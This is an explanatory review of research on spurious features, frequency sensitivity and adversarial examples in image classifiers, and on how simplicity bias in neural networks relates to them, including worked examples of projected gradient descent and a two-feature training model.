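# Why neural networks learn spurious features and are vulnerable to high-frequency anomalies and adversarial examples, and whether simplicity helps

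## What are spurious features, high-frequency anomalies and adversarial examples?

A neural network that classifies images takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns a label, such as "waterbird" or "panda". Such networks match or exceed people on many standard recognition tests, but they also fail in ways that people rarely do. Some classify an object by spurious features, such as its surroundings. Some lose most of their accuracy when a high-frequency anomaly, a faint, fine-grained pattern, covers the image. Ordinary networks also mislabel adversarial examples, which are images whose pixels an attacker has altered by amounts too small to notice but calculated to change the network's answer.

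### Training a classifier

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights, written together as θ. It takes an image, computes a score for each possible label, and predicts the label with the highest score. Training uses examples (x, y), where x is an image and y is its correct label. The loss function L(θ, x, y) is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the examples small.

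Gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps. At each step, the computer takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which is, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with the next batch. Because nothing in this procedure refers to birds or pandas, the network can learn any pattern in the pixels that lowers the average loss.

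An overparameterised network has more weights than it needs to fit its training examples exactly. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) note in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* that such networks can fit even random pairings of inputs and outputs with 100% accuracy. A great many functions fit the same training examples but differ on other inputs, so the examples alone do not determine which function the network will compute. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues (2024) trained networks to reproduce a photograph from 40% of its pixels. Ordinary networks filled the gaps with smooth areas of grey. A network they built to have no preference among functions matched the training pixels perfectly, but its values for the remaining pixels looked essentially random.

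So something other than the data must determine which function the network learns. One factor is simplicity bias, the tendency of a trained network to represent a simple function when several fit the data (the next section discusses what "simple" can mean). Designers can also use regularisation, which means adding something to training that favours some functions over others. The most common form is weight decay, also known as an ℓ2 penalty. It adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss, where λ is a constant and ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, so a weight stays large only if its size reduces the original loss by more than it increases the penalty.

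### Spurious features

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The bird's shape is a core feature, which means it determines the label. The background is a spurious feature, or shortcut, because it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it.

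Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions, and reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images. They also measured accuracy separately for each of the four pairings of bird and background. The lowest of the four, the worst-group accuracy, was 60.0%. The network had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones, and because such images are rare, these errors barely lowered the average.

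A network can learn to recognise the birds well in all four groups, but ordinary training leads to a different solution. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) trains the network to lower the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, which requires a group label for each training image. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that group DRO has a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds, close to its mean accuracy of 93.5%.

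### Image frequency and high-frequency anomalies

Any digital image is a sum of wave patterns. Each pattern consists of parallel stripes that shade smoothly from light to dark and back across the whole image, and the patterns differ in the spacing, direction, strength and position of their stripes. The Fourier transform calculates how much of each pattern an image contains, and adding the patterns back together restores the image exactly.

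Image frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the picture. Frequency zero is a uniform grey. Low frequencies, of a few cycles per image, give the broad layout, such as a bright sky above a dark shore, while high frequencies give fine detail such as fur, grain and sharp edges. An image 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles, because each cycle needs at least one light and one dark pixel. In photographs of natural scenes, most of the variation in brightness is at low frequencies.

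In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added wave patterns, one at a time, to the test images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.2% of the clean images correctly. Some patterns reduced its accuracy to below 30% while shifting a typical pixel by only a few per cent of the brightness range. Stronger versions reduced it to below 10%, though people could still recognise the objects. The network was highly sensitive to patterns at all but the lowest frequencies.

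Noise affects people and networks differently. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) showed 14 people and 76 networks the same photographs, with noise added in one frequency band at a time. Noise impaired human recognition in a band one octave wide (a doubling of frequency), from around 28 to 56 cycles per image, while the networks' bands were between 2.3 and 6 octaves wide. Noise finer than the human band, and some coarser noise, therefore impairs networks but not people. This is one reason not to treat the whole problem as one of fine detail. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in two newer models that handle both images and text, noise of equal strength also reduced accuracy much more at some frequencies than at others.

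### Adversarial examples

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known illustration. A network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then use the network's gradients to compute a faint pattern for that photograph and add it to the image. The pattern looks like random speckle, and the two pictures look the same to a person, but the network labels the new one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

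Formally, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The attacker varies only δ, while the weights θ, the image x and the label y stay fixed. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. To make the network predict a particular wrong label, the attacker instead minimises the loss for that label within the same budget.

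The size ‖δ‖ depends on the choice of norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes (ordinary straight-line distance), so an ℓ2 budget limits the combined change, which the attacker can spread over many pixels or concentrate in a few. Computers usually store brightness in 256 levels, from 0 to 255, which is why ℓ∞ budgets appear as fractions of 255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers the standard budgets: 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes changes of 3/255 as virtually imperceptible.

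A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 and an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, over three times the usual ℓ2 budget. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1, whereas two different ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart, according to the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*.

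An input's margin is its distance to the nearest point where the predicted label changes. An attack on a correctly classified input can succeed only if its budget is at least as large as the margin. The Lipschitz constant K of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, so moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most K × d. Suppose the top score leads every other score by at least 2, and each of those leads has a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. Then the margin is at least 2/10 = 0.2, because no shorter change can close the gap. A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself guarantee a large margin, since halving every score halves both K and the lead but leaves the margin unchanged.

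### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Training and attack use the same calculus. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the direction in which to improve the network; the gradient with respect to the pixels gives the direction in which to spoil the image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used it in a single step, raising or lowering every pixel by the full ε according to the sign of its gradient. The stronger and now standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for both attack and defence. For an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

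1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a small step α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Project: set any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and keep all values within the valid brightness range.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

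Each round replaces x′ with Π(x′ + α · sign(∇ₓL)), where Π is the projection. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8 brightness levels, α = 2 and seven rounds, so a pixel with an original value of 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the attack starts it at 97 and its gradient stays positive, the pixel rises by 2 each round until it reaches 107. The next step takes it to 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself and, whenever the total change is longer than ε, shrinks it to length ε.

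PGD may miss the worst δ because the loss can have more than one local maximum. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. A better attack might fool the network on more inputs, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one. Researchers now commonly measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

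Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. The objective becomes

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

At each step the computer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current weights, and then makes an ordinary gradient-descent update on the attacked images with their original labels. It must compute new attacks every time because updating the weights changes the most damaging δ. Seven rounds of PGD add seven gradient calculations to every update, so the method takes much more computation than ordinary training.

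Adversarial training partly works. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues could reach 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training, it scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's survey has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so it still misclassifies about one image in four under attack, including those it gets wrong without an attack. Robust networks also still lose clean accuracy. Across the survey's CIFAR-10 networks in that ℓ∞ category, clean accuracy was on average 7.6 percentage points lower than in ordinary networks of the same or a related design.

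### Two meanings of frequency

"Frequency" has two meanings in this subject, and He, Hu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* that many people confuse them. Image frequency is how quickly brightness varies from one pixel to the next, while function frequency is how quickly the network's output varies as the whole input changes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, call function frequency "response frequency" and connect it to adversarial attacks. If the function has strong high-frequency parts, a small change to a pixel may cause a large change in the output.

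Image frequency can be high while function frequency is low, and vice versa. A classifier that multiplies the image by a fine checkerboard of +1s and −1s and adds up the result responds only to the finest detail, the highest image frequency. But its output is a linear function of the pixels, so its function frequency is low. A classifier that measures only average brightness, which is image frequency zero, has a very high function frequency if it switches its label a thousand times as the image goes from black to white.

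Xu and colleagues found that networks often fit the low-frequency parts of a function before the high-frequency parts. The image frequencies that a network learns first, as He and colleagues explain, depend on which ones dominate the dataset. In photographs those are usually the low ones, but Xu and colleagues' finding does not by itself imply that networks learn coarse image content before fine detail. Remedies can also affect one kind of frequency without controlling the other. Blurring every picture removes high image frequencies, but the output may still change abruptly when the coarse shading changes slightly. A penalty on abrupt changes of output still allows the network to use fine detail.

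### Simplicity as cause and as remedy

Researchers have blamed these failures on simplicity bias, a preference for simple functions, and have also proposed it as the remedy. Teney and colleagues call the bias desirable when it keeps an overparameterised network from overfitting, and a curse when it leads to shortcuts. Yin and colleagues cite an experiment with handwritten digits in which the position of a single pixel revealed the label. Networks that had learned the simplest rule, which was to look for that pixel, did poorly once the experimenters removed it.

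Researchers have attributed adversarial examples both to too much complexity and to too little. The early explanations were that networks are extremely nonlinear and insufficiently regularised, so simplicity would help. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and Mądry and colleagues argued that resisting attack requires a more complicated boundary between classes.

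Strong weight decay can lower or raise worst-group accuracy, depending on the training method. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues raised the weight-decay constant λ from 0.0001 to 1.0, which strongly pushes the network towards small weights. Worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3% under ordinary training but rose from 76.9% to 84.6% under group DRO, with the same kind of network and the same photographs.

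## What makes a function simple, and why do neural networks favour simple ones?

A function can be simple in one respect and complicated in another, so "simplicity bias" can mean several things. Researchers use at least seven measures of simplicity, some based on the function itself and others on the weights of the network that computes it.

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each with many units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The most common activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the output is a linear function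 of the input within each one.

### Seven measures and where they disagree

One function takes a string of seven bits, each 0 or 1, and returns the last bit. Another, called parity, takes the same input and returns 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | A function is simple if | Last bit | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces | few flat pieces make up the boundary between its classes | 1 piece | 7 parallel pieces, one between each total and the next |
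| Function frequency | its output varies slowly as the input changes | low | the highest possible |
| Description length | a short program can produce its outputs | short | short |
| Input directions | its output depends on few directions in input space | 1 (the last bit) | 1 (the sum of the bits) |
| Rank | few directions carry nearly all of a weight matrix | 1 in the first layer | 1 in the first layer |
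| Weight size | a network can compute it with small weights | small | larger |
| Sensitivity | small changes to the input rarely change the output | 1 of 7 single-bit changes matters | all 7 matter |

Parity is about as simple as returning the last bit when measured by description length, input directions or rank, but it is as complex as a function of seven bits can be when measured by frequency or sensitivity. Several works, including *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, discussed below, use a single measure, so any claim that networks "prefer simplicity" needs to specify which measure it means.

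Description length is the most widely applicable measure. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute K in general, so researchers estimate it by writing the function's outputs as a string and compressing it, usually with a Lempel–Ziv method, which looks for repeated patterns. Weight size is the least direct measure. If the weights and constant that enter a ReLU unit are multiplied by ten and the weights that leave it are divided by ten, the sum of squared weights changes but the function does not.

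Simplicity is harder to measure in image classifiers than in seven-bit functions. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that earlier methods, such as checking how close the decision boundary is to linear, depended on carefully controlled datasets. It proposes a measure based on frequency.

### Random weights mostly give simple functions

Part of the bias is present before training. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output bit. Seven bits have 2⁷ = 128 possible settings, and a function can assign either output to each, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The network can represent almost all of them. The researchers drew up to ten billion random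 sets of weights and counted how often each function appeared.

Some functions appeared over and over in the ten billion draws. If every function were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The counts closely followed a formula in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(r × ln 2¹²⁸), or about 1/(89r). By that formula, the most common function turns up about once in 89 draws and is about 10³⁹ times as likely as the least common. All the high-probability functions had short descriptions. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made very little difference.

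The explanation concerns the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of the weights to the function that the network then computes. Many settings give the same function, but some functions occupy a far larger share of the possible settings than others. For maps of this kind, a result from algorithmic information theory limits the probability of a function f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on f. A function with a long description must therefore be rare. The bound does not prove that a given map is biased, since it sets only an upper limit. The experiment supplies that evidence.

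Rahaman and colleagues found a related effect when they trained a ReLU network to reproduce a sum of waves and then moved its weights a short way in random directions. The high-frequency waves in its output deteriorated much more than the low-frequency ones. High frequencies require many weights to have precisely matched values, and few settings of the weights meet that condition.

The measures can disagree, as they do on parity, but they agree more often than not on the functions that random networks compute. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the probability of a random network computing a function also correlated with the size of the smallest logical expression for it and with two measures of sensitivity. The measures still differed in which regularities they captured.

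To explain trained networks, the argument must also assume that gradient descent is roughly equally likely to end at any of the weight settings that fit the data. If so, it will usually arrive at a simple function, because simple functions occupy most of those settings. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) cite a comparison across many datasets and architectures in which gradient descent reached functions with approximately the same probabilities as random sampling of weights that fit the data. This supports the assumption as an approximation, though they accept that gradient descent may add useful biases of its own.

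### Activation functions can raise or lower complexity

Not all neural networks are biased towards simple functions. *Neural Redshift* examined networks with random weights and two inputs, computing each network's output at every point of a grid and treating the result as a greyscale picture. It measured the picture's complexity in three ways: the average frequency of its component waves, the average order of its component polynomials, and how well it compresses. The three measures agreed closely.

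ReLU networks produced smooth pictures at every depth from one to six layers, even with weights ten times the usual size. In networks with tanh (an S-shaped curve), Gaussian or sine activation functions, complexity rose steeply as the weights or the number of layers increased. The difference arises partly because multiplying all of a ReLU unit's weights and its constant by ten multiplies its output by ten without changing the output's shape, whereas the same change turns a tanh unit's gentle slope into an abrupt step.

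Other components also affect complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, lowered complexity for every activation function. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard mean and spread, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal values by one another, as the attention layers of language models do, raised complexity. The number of units per layer had no effect. An untrained GPT-2, an early language model, generated fairly repetitive sequences of tokens. Replacing its activation functions with tanh or sine made the sequences more complex, while using ReLUs made them simpler.

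These differences persisted after training. The researchers trained networks on a variant of the parity task, in which the network must add several integers from 0 to 15, divide the sum by M, and decide whether the remainder is at most M/2. The smaller M is, the faster the answer alternates as the sum grows. ReLU networks solved the task for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 they could fit the training examples perfectly and still failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions after the researchers tuned a constant that scales each unit's total input. The faster-alternating versions needed a larger constant. Starting a simplicity-biased network from weights that computed a complex function did not lead it to a complex solution, which suggests that the architecture matters more than the starting point.

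### How strong the bias has to be

Simple functions are so rare that a mild preference for them would not offset the greater number of complex ones. The number of functions with a description length of K bits grows roughly as 2^K. Mingard and colleagues found that the probability of an ordinary network with random weights computing any particular function falls roughly as 2^−K. The two effects cancel, so the network is about as likely to compute a function of one complexity as of another.

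If the bias were slightly weaker, complex functions would be more likely as a group than simple ones. If each function's probability fell only as 2^(−0.8K), the functions at each level of complexity would have a combined probability proportional to 2^(0.2K). Functions with descriptions 50 bits longer would then be, as a group, 2¹⁰ or about 1,000 times more likely.

To test this, the researchers used ten-layer tanh networks and varied σ, the spread of the initial weights, because a larger σ weakens the bias towards simple functions. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 seven-bit inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64, and repeated this from 1,000 random starts. With σ = 1, which gives a bias like that of ReLU networks, the networks did well on simple target functions. With σ = 8, they did much worse and usually found functions more complex than the target, even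 though the simplest functions still had about 10²⁵ times the average probability. The networks could not predict very complex targets with either value of σ.

The same pattern appeared with small sets of real images: larger initial weights and more layers led to more errors on new images, both for 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and for 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. When Mingard, Rees and colleagues replaced a quarter or half of the digit labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the strongly biased networks shrank. They could not repeat the full probability calculation at this scale, so the link to image classifiers depends on the similarity between the two sets of results. The paper's supplement says that, as far as they know, nobody had compared the complexity measures on these image datasets.

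The result explains why large networks generalise at all, but Ard Louis, one of the researchers, acknowledges in a University of Oxford article that it does not explain why one architecture does better than another. It also does not imply that more simplicity is always better. The researchers could weaken the bias towards simple functions but could not strengthen it much, and they note that too strong a bias would prevent networks from learning complex functions.

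### Training begins with simple functions

Networks trained by gradient descent also tend to learn low frequencies before high ones, which is called spectral bias. In a second experiment, Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles across the input range in steps of 5. The network learned the lower frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as strong as the lowest and fitting it would have reduced the error most.

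One possible explanation for why networks learn slow waves before fast ones is that the sizes of the layers' weight matrices limit the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope of the function it computes. A wave of amplitude 1 with 5 cycles per unit of input has a maximum slope of about 31, and one with 50 cycles has a maximum slope of about 314. Gradient descent enlarges the weights only gradually, so the network cannot become steep enough to fit the fast waves until later in training. In measurements taken during training, the weight matrices grew as the network fitted higher frequencies.

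Spectral bias affects what a network learns from faulty labels. Rahaman and colleagues added wave-shaped errors to the labels of MNIST digits. The network learned slowly varying errors along with the digits, which made its predictions of the true labels worse. When the errors varied rapidly, its predictions improved at first, then worsened as it began to fit the errors. High frequencies are easier to learn when the inputs lie on a complicated curved surface within the input space.

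Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could account for. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on batches of examples.) Let F be the network's prediction, L the linear classifier's prediction and Y the correct label. The mutual information I(F; Y) is the amount that F reveals about Y, and I(F; Y | L) is the amount that F still reveals to someone who already knows L. The difference,

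μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L),

is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier explains.

In one task, a network learned to tell the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. When it first matched the linear classifier's performance, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information about the labels (μ was 80% of I(F; Y)). A random classifier that revealed as much about the labels as the linear one accounted for 31%, so the overlap was specific to linear functions. As training continued, the network learned non-linear patterns but kept what it shared with the linear classifier, even after it fitted every training example. Training used no weight decay or other explicit regularisation. The researchers caution that the network's decision boundary may be very complicated even at the early stage, since the result requires only that its predictions largely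 agree with a linear classifier's.

Mathematical work supports this picture in restricted settings. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) describes networks that learn a target function one part at a time. Before each new part, training slows near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at its minimum. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves, without assuming any particular structure in the data, that two-layer networks develop a simplicity bias. The proof relies on the weights being small early in training, when a simpler function can approximate the network.

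### Dependence on a few input directions

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines simplicity bias by the number of input directions a network uses. A network has the bias if a small set of directions determines its output and the remaining directions would also be enough to classify the inputs accurately.

They prove this for a broad family of datasets. Suppose the first coordinate of the input is positive in one class and negative in the other, so a single threshold separates them. Each of the other coordinates is near 0 in one class and near +1 or −1 in the other, so separating the classes with it takes two thresholds. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of unlimited width then learns to use only the first coordinate, however many others are available, provided that training converges and some technical conditions hold. A classifier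 that used all the coordinates could be much more robust.

The researchers then tested finite networks on real images. They used a pretrained ResNet-50 to turn each image into 2,048 numbers and trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on those numbers. To find out which directions mattered, they kept an image's values along a few directions and replaced the rest with another image's values. On Waterbirds, keeping three directions gave 91.5% accuracy, compared with 91.9% on the original inputs. On Imagenette, a ten-class photograph dataset, keeping ten directions gave 75.9%, compared with 79.5% on the originals. New networks trained without the chosen directions also reached high accuracy, so the first networks had left useful information unused. Because the inputs had already passed through a trained network, these results do not show that a classifier depends on three directions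 in pixel space.

The same experiments separate dependence on few directions from low rank. Morwani and colleagues calculate the effective rank of a weight matrix as

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ².

The σᵢ are the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches inputs along its main directions. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. The first layer's effective rank fell sharply during training with one common scale of initial weights, but stayed high with another, at which the weights move little from their starting values. Even in the second case, six directions determined nearly all the Waterbirds predictions.

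The unused directions can make a classifier more robust. The researchers trained a second network on them and averaged its scores with the first network's. The pair was much more robust to random noise in the 2,048 numbers than two ordinary networks were. The pair's mistakes on Waterbirds also overlapped less. The network with fewer errors shared about 85% of them with the other, compared with about 97% for two ordinary networks.

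### Tasks that need more complex functions

If the activation function largely sets the preferred level of complexity, changing it should help on tasks for which ReLU networks are too simple. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) optimised the activation function for each dataset. The function was defined by its height at about 50 points, joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the function fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the function to lower the network's loss on examples held back from training. Each round began with new random weights, so that the function would not be fitted to a single starting point. The researchers measured complexity by following a straight line between two training inputs and adding up every rise and fall in the network's output.

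On four standard image-classification datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the learned functions gave little or no improvement. When the search began from a ReLU, it ended close to the GELU, a smoothed ReLU already in wide use. The results were different on other tasks:

- **Regression on images.** The researchers asked networks to predict a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes. Learned activation functions clearly improved accuracy, and more complex networks were more accurate. Complexity and accuracy showed no such link in classification.
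- **Tables of data.** On 16 datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data by a series of yes-or-no questions. Learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied, and on some datasets ReLU networks were already close to it.
- **Arithmetic and algebra.** Across 22 tasks, such as addition with remainders, ReLU networks averaged 19.9% accuracy. A single activation function learned on all the tasks together reached 61.5%. Functions learned on one task and tried on all 22 averaged 54.0%. In one version of addition, the learned function also made training about ten times faster.

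Changing only the activation function also changed which of two features a network relied on. All these tests used small, fully connected networks, and modern architectures may already weaken the bias by other means. Complexity does not explain every gain. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, networks that predicted digits as numerical values reached different accuracies with ReLUs than with learned activation functions, even at the same measured complexity.

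## Why does a network rely on a spurious feature when a better one is available?

A network that picks up a spurious feature early in training soon classifies most of the training examples correctly. Those examples then add little to the gradient, so the network's reliance on the core feature grows slowly or not at all. The few examples that contradict the spurious feature could still correct the network, but it can memorise them instead, because each image has enough incidental detail to identify it. Experiments and small mathematical models support each step, though most of the evidence comes from artificial data.

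### Experiments with simple and complex features

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each predict the label perfectly but differ in simplicity. They counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary using only that feature needs fewer linear pieces to classify the data.

In most of these datasets, an input is a list of numbers, one per feature. For a linear feature, one class has values from 0.1 to 1 and the other from −1 to −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. For a k-slab feature, the two classes occupy k alternating bands, so separating them takes k − 1 thresholds. The LMS-5 dataset has one linear feature and 49 five-slab features. An image version, MNIST-CIFAR, joins a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class pairs zeros with cars, and the other pairs ones with trucks.

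To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers randomised a feature by replacing its value in each test example with the value from another example chosen at random. This breaks the feature's link to the label and leaves everything else unchanged. They then measured how well the network's output still ranked one class above the other, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

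On LMS-5, randomising the linear feature reduced the score to 0.5. Randomising all 49 slab features together left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the network's outputs, although networks trained on the slab features alone reached 100% accuracy. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one. On MNIST-CIFAR, four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of the four reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

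Changing the optimiser, activation function, weight decay or size of the initial weights made no difference. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, using data with one linear feature, one three-slab feature and many inputs of pure noise. The weights on the linear feature grow large, while those on the slab feature barely move from their starting values.

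The networks relied on the simple linear feature even when it was the worse predictor. In another dataset, the linear feature was uninformative for 10% of examples, so no classifier using it alone could exceed 95% accuracy, while each of the 49 seven-slab features still allowed 100%. The networks reached about 95% on new examples, even after a search over 180 combinations of training settings. In this case, simplicity bias reduced accuracy on ordinary test data, without a distribution shift or an attacker.

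### Small margins, and two remedies that failed

Relying on one feature also makes a network easier to attack. Suppose a classifier combines 50 features equally, and an attacker must change about 25 of them by one unit each to alter its answer. The ℓ2 size of that attack is √25 = 5. If the classifier uses only one of the features, an attack of size 1 is enough.

Shah and colleagues found universal perturbations, small changes that each cause errors when added to many different inputs. The linear feature accounted for 99.6% of the perturbation on LMS-5, and the digit accounted for 99.3% on MNIST-CIFAR. On the artificial data, networks with different architectures had nearly the same universal perturbation because they all relied on the same feature. This may help explain why attacks designed for one network often work on another.

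Combining several networks did not improve accuracy when one feature was simpler than the rest. With a linear feature that allowed only 75% accuracy, ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%, because every network had learned the same feature and made the same mistakes. When all the features were five-slab, different networks learned different features, and averaging ten of them raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

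Adversarial training improved robustness without changing which features the networks used. On MNIST-CIFAR with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.30, it raised robust accuracy from about zero to between 98% and 99%, but the networks still did not use the photographs. A second dataset had ten five-slab features and ten more complex seven-slab features. A classifier that used all 20 could have a margin of 0.62, while one that used only the five-slab features could have at most 0.30. For budgets up to 0.25, adversarial training produced fully robust networks that used only the five-slab features. At budgets of 0.30 and above, where robustness requires the seven-slab features, training failed and the networks did no better than chance.

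### How far the artificial datasets reach

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) suggests that the same bias could account for spurious features and adversarial examples in ordinary networks. Several NeurIPS reviewers thought this went too far. One wrote that the paper overused the word "explains", since it studied toy data. Another pointed out that someone can always construct a dataset on which a simplicity-biased method fails, and called generalizing to other datasets "a large leap of faith". The same reviewer noted that although it is plausible that digits are simpler than photographs in the paper's sense, nobody had shown it.

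Despite this objection, the experiments show that a network can ignore a perfectly good feature that it is able to learn, though they don't establish how often this happens with photographs, where features overlap and few predict the label perfectly.

A third reviewer asked whether a network would keep using a complex feature it had already learned, so Shah and colleagues added an experiment to test this. They started training from weights that used seven-slab features, then introduced a linear feature. The network came to rely on the linear feature but still relied partly on the slabs. When the starting weights were at least half random, it switched to the linear feature entirely. The reviewer also suggested that the cross-entropy loss might cause the preference for the linear feature. This is the standard loss for classification, and it penalises a network according to the logarithm of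 the probability it gives to the correct label.

### A two-feature example by hand

A classifier with two weights is enough to show how the preference arises. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a be another sign that equals y with probability α. The input is

x = (β_c·y, β_s·a),

where β_c and β_s set the sizes of the core and spurious features. The classifier computes the score f = w_c·β_c·y + w_s·β_s·a and predicts its sign. It is right when y·f is positive. For a linear classifier, y·f is also proportional to the margin, with a negative value meaning that the input is on the wrong side of the boundary.

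The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−y·f)). One example changes the weights in the direction

q·y·x, where q = 1/(1 + exp(y·f)).

The factor q is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. If both weights start at zero, q is ½ for every example, so the first step depends only on the average of y·x. The core entry is always β_c, because y·y = 1. The spurious entry is β_s when a equals y and −β_s when it does not, which averages to β_s(2α − 1). The first step is therefore proportional to

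(β_c, β_s(2α − 1)).

With β_c = 1, β_s = 2 and α = 0.9, the step is proportional to (1, 1.6), so the spurious feature gains more weight even though it is wrong for one example in ten. For the majority, where a = y, y·f is proportional to 1 × 1 + 2 × 1.6 = 4.2. For the minority, it is proportional to 1 × 1 − 2 × 1.6 = −2.2. After one step, the classifier gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong.

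Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a similar result for a simplified model of neural networks. If the spurious feature's strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the core feature's strength, then early in training the expected score is positive for majority examples and negative for minority ones. They don't define "strength", but if it means β², their condition matches the calculation above. They also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and found that, for landbirds on land, its output for the background alone settled much sooner than its output for the bird alone.

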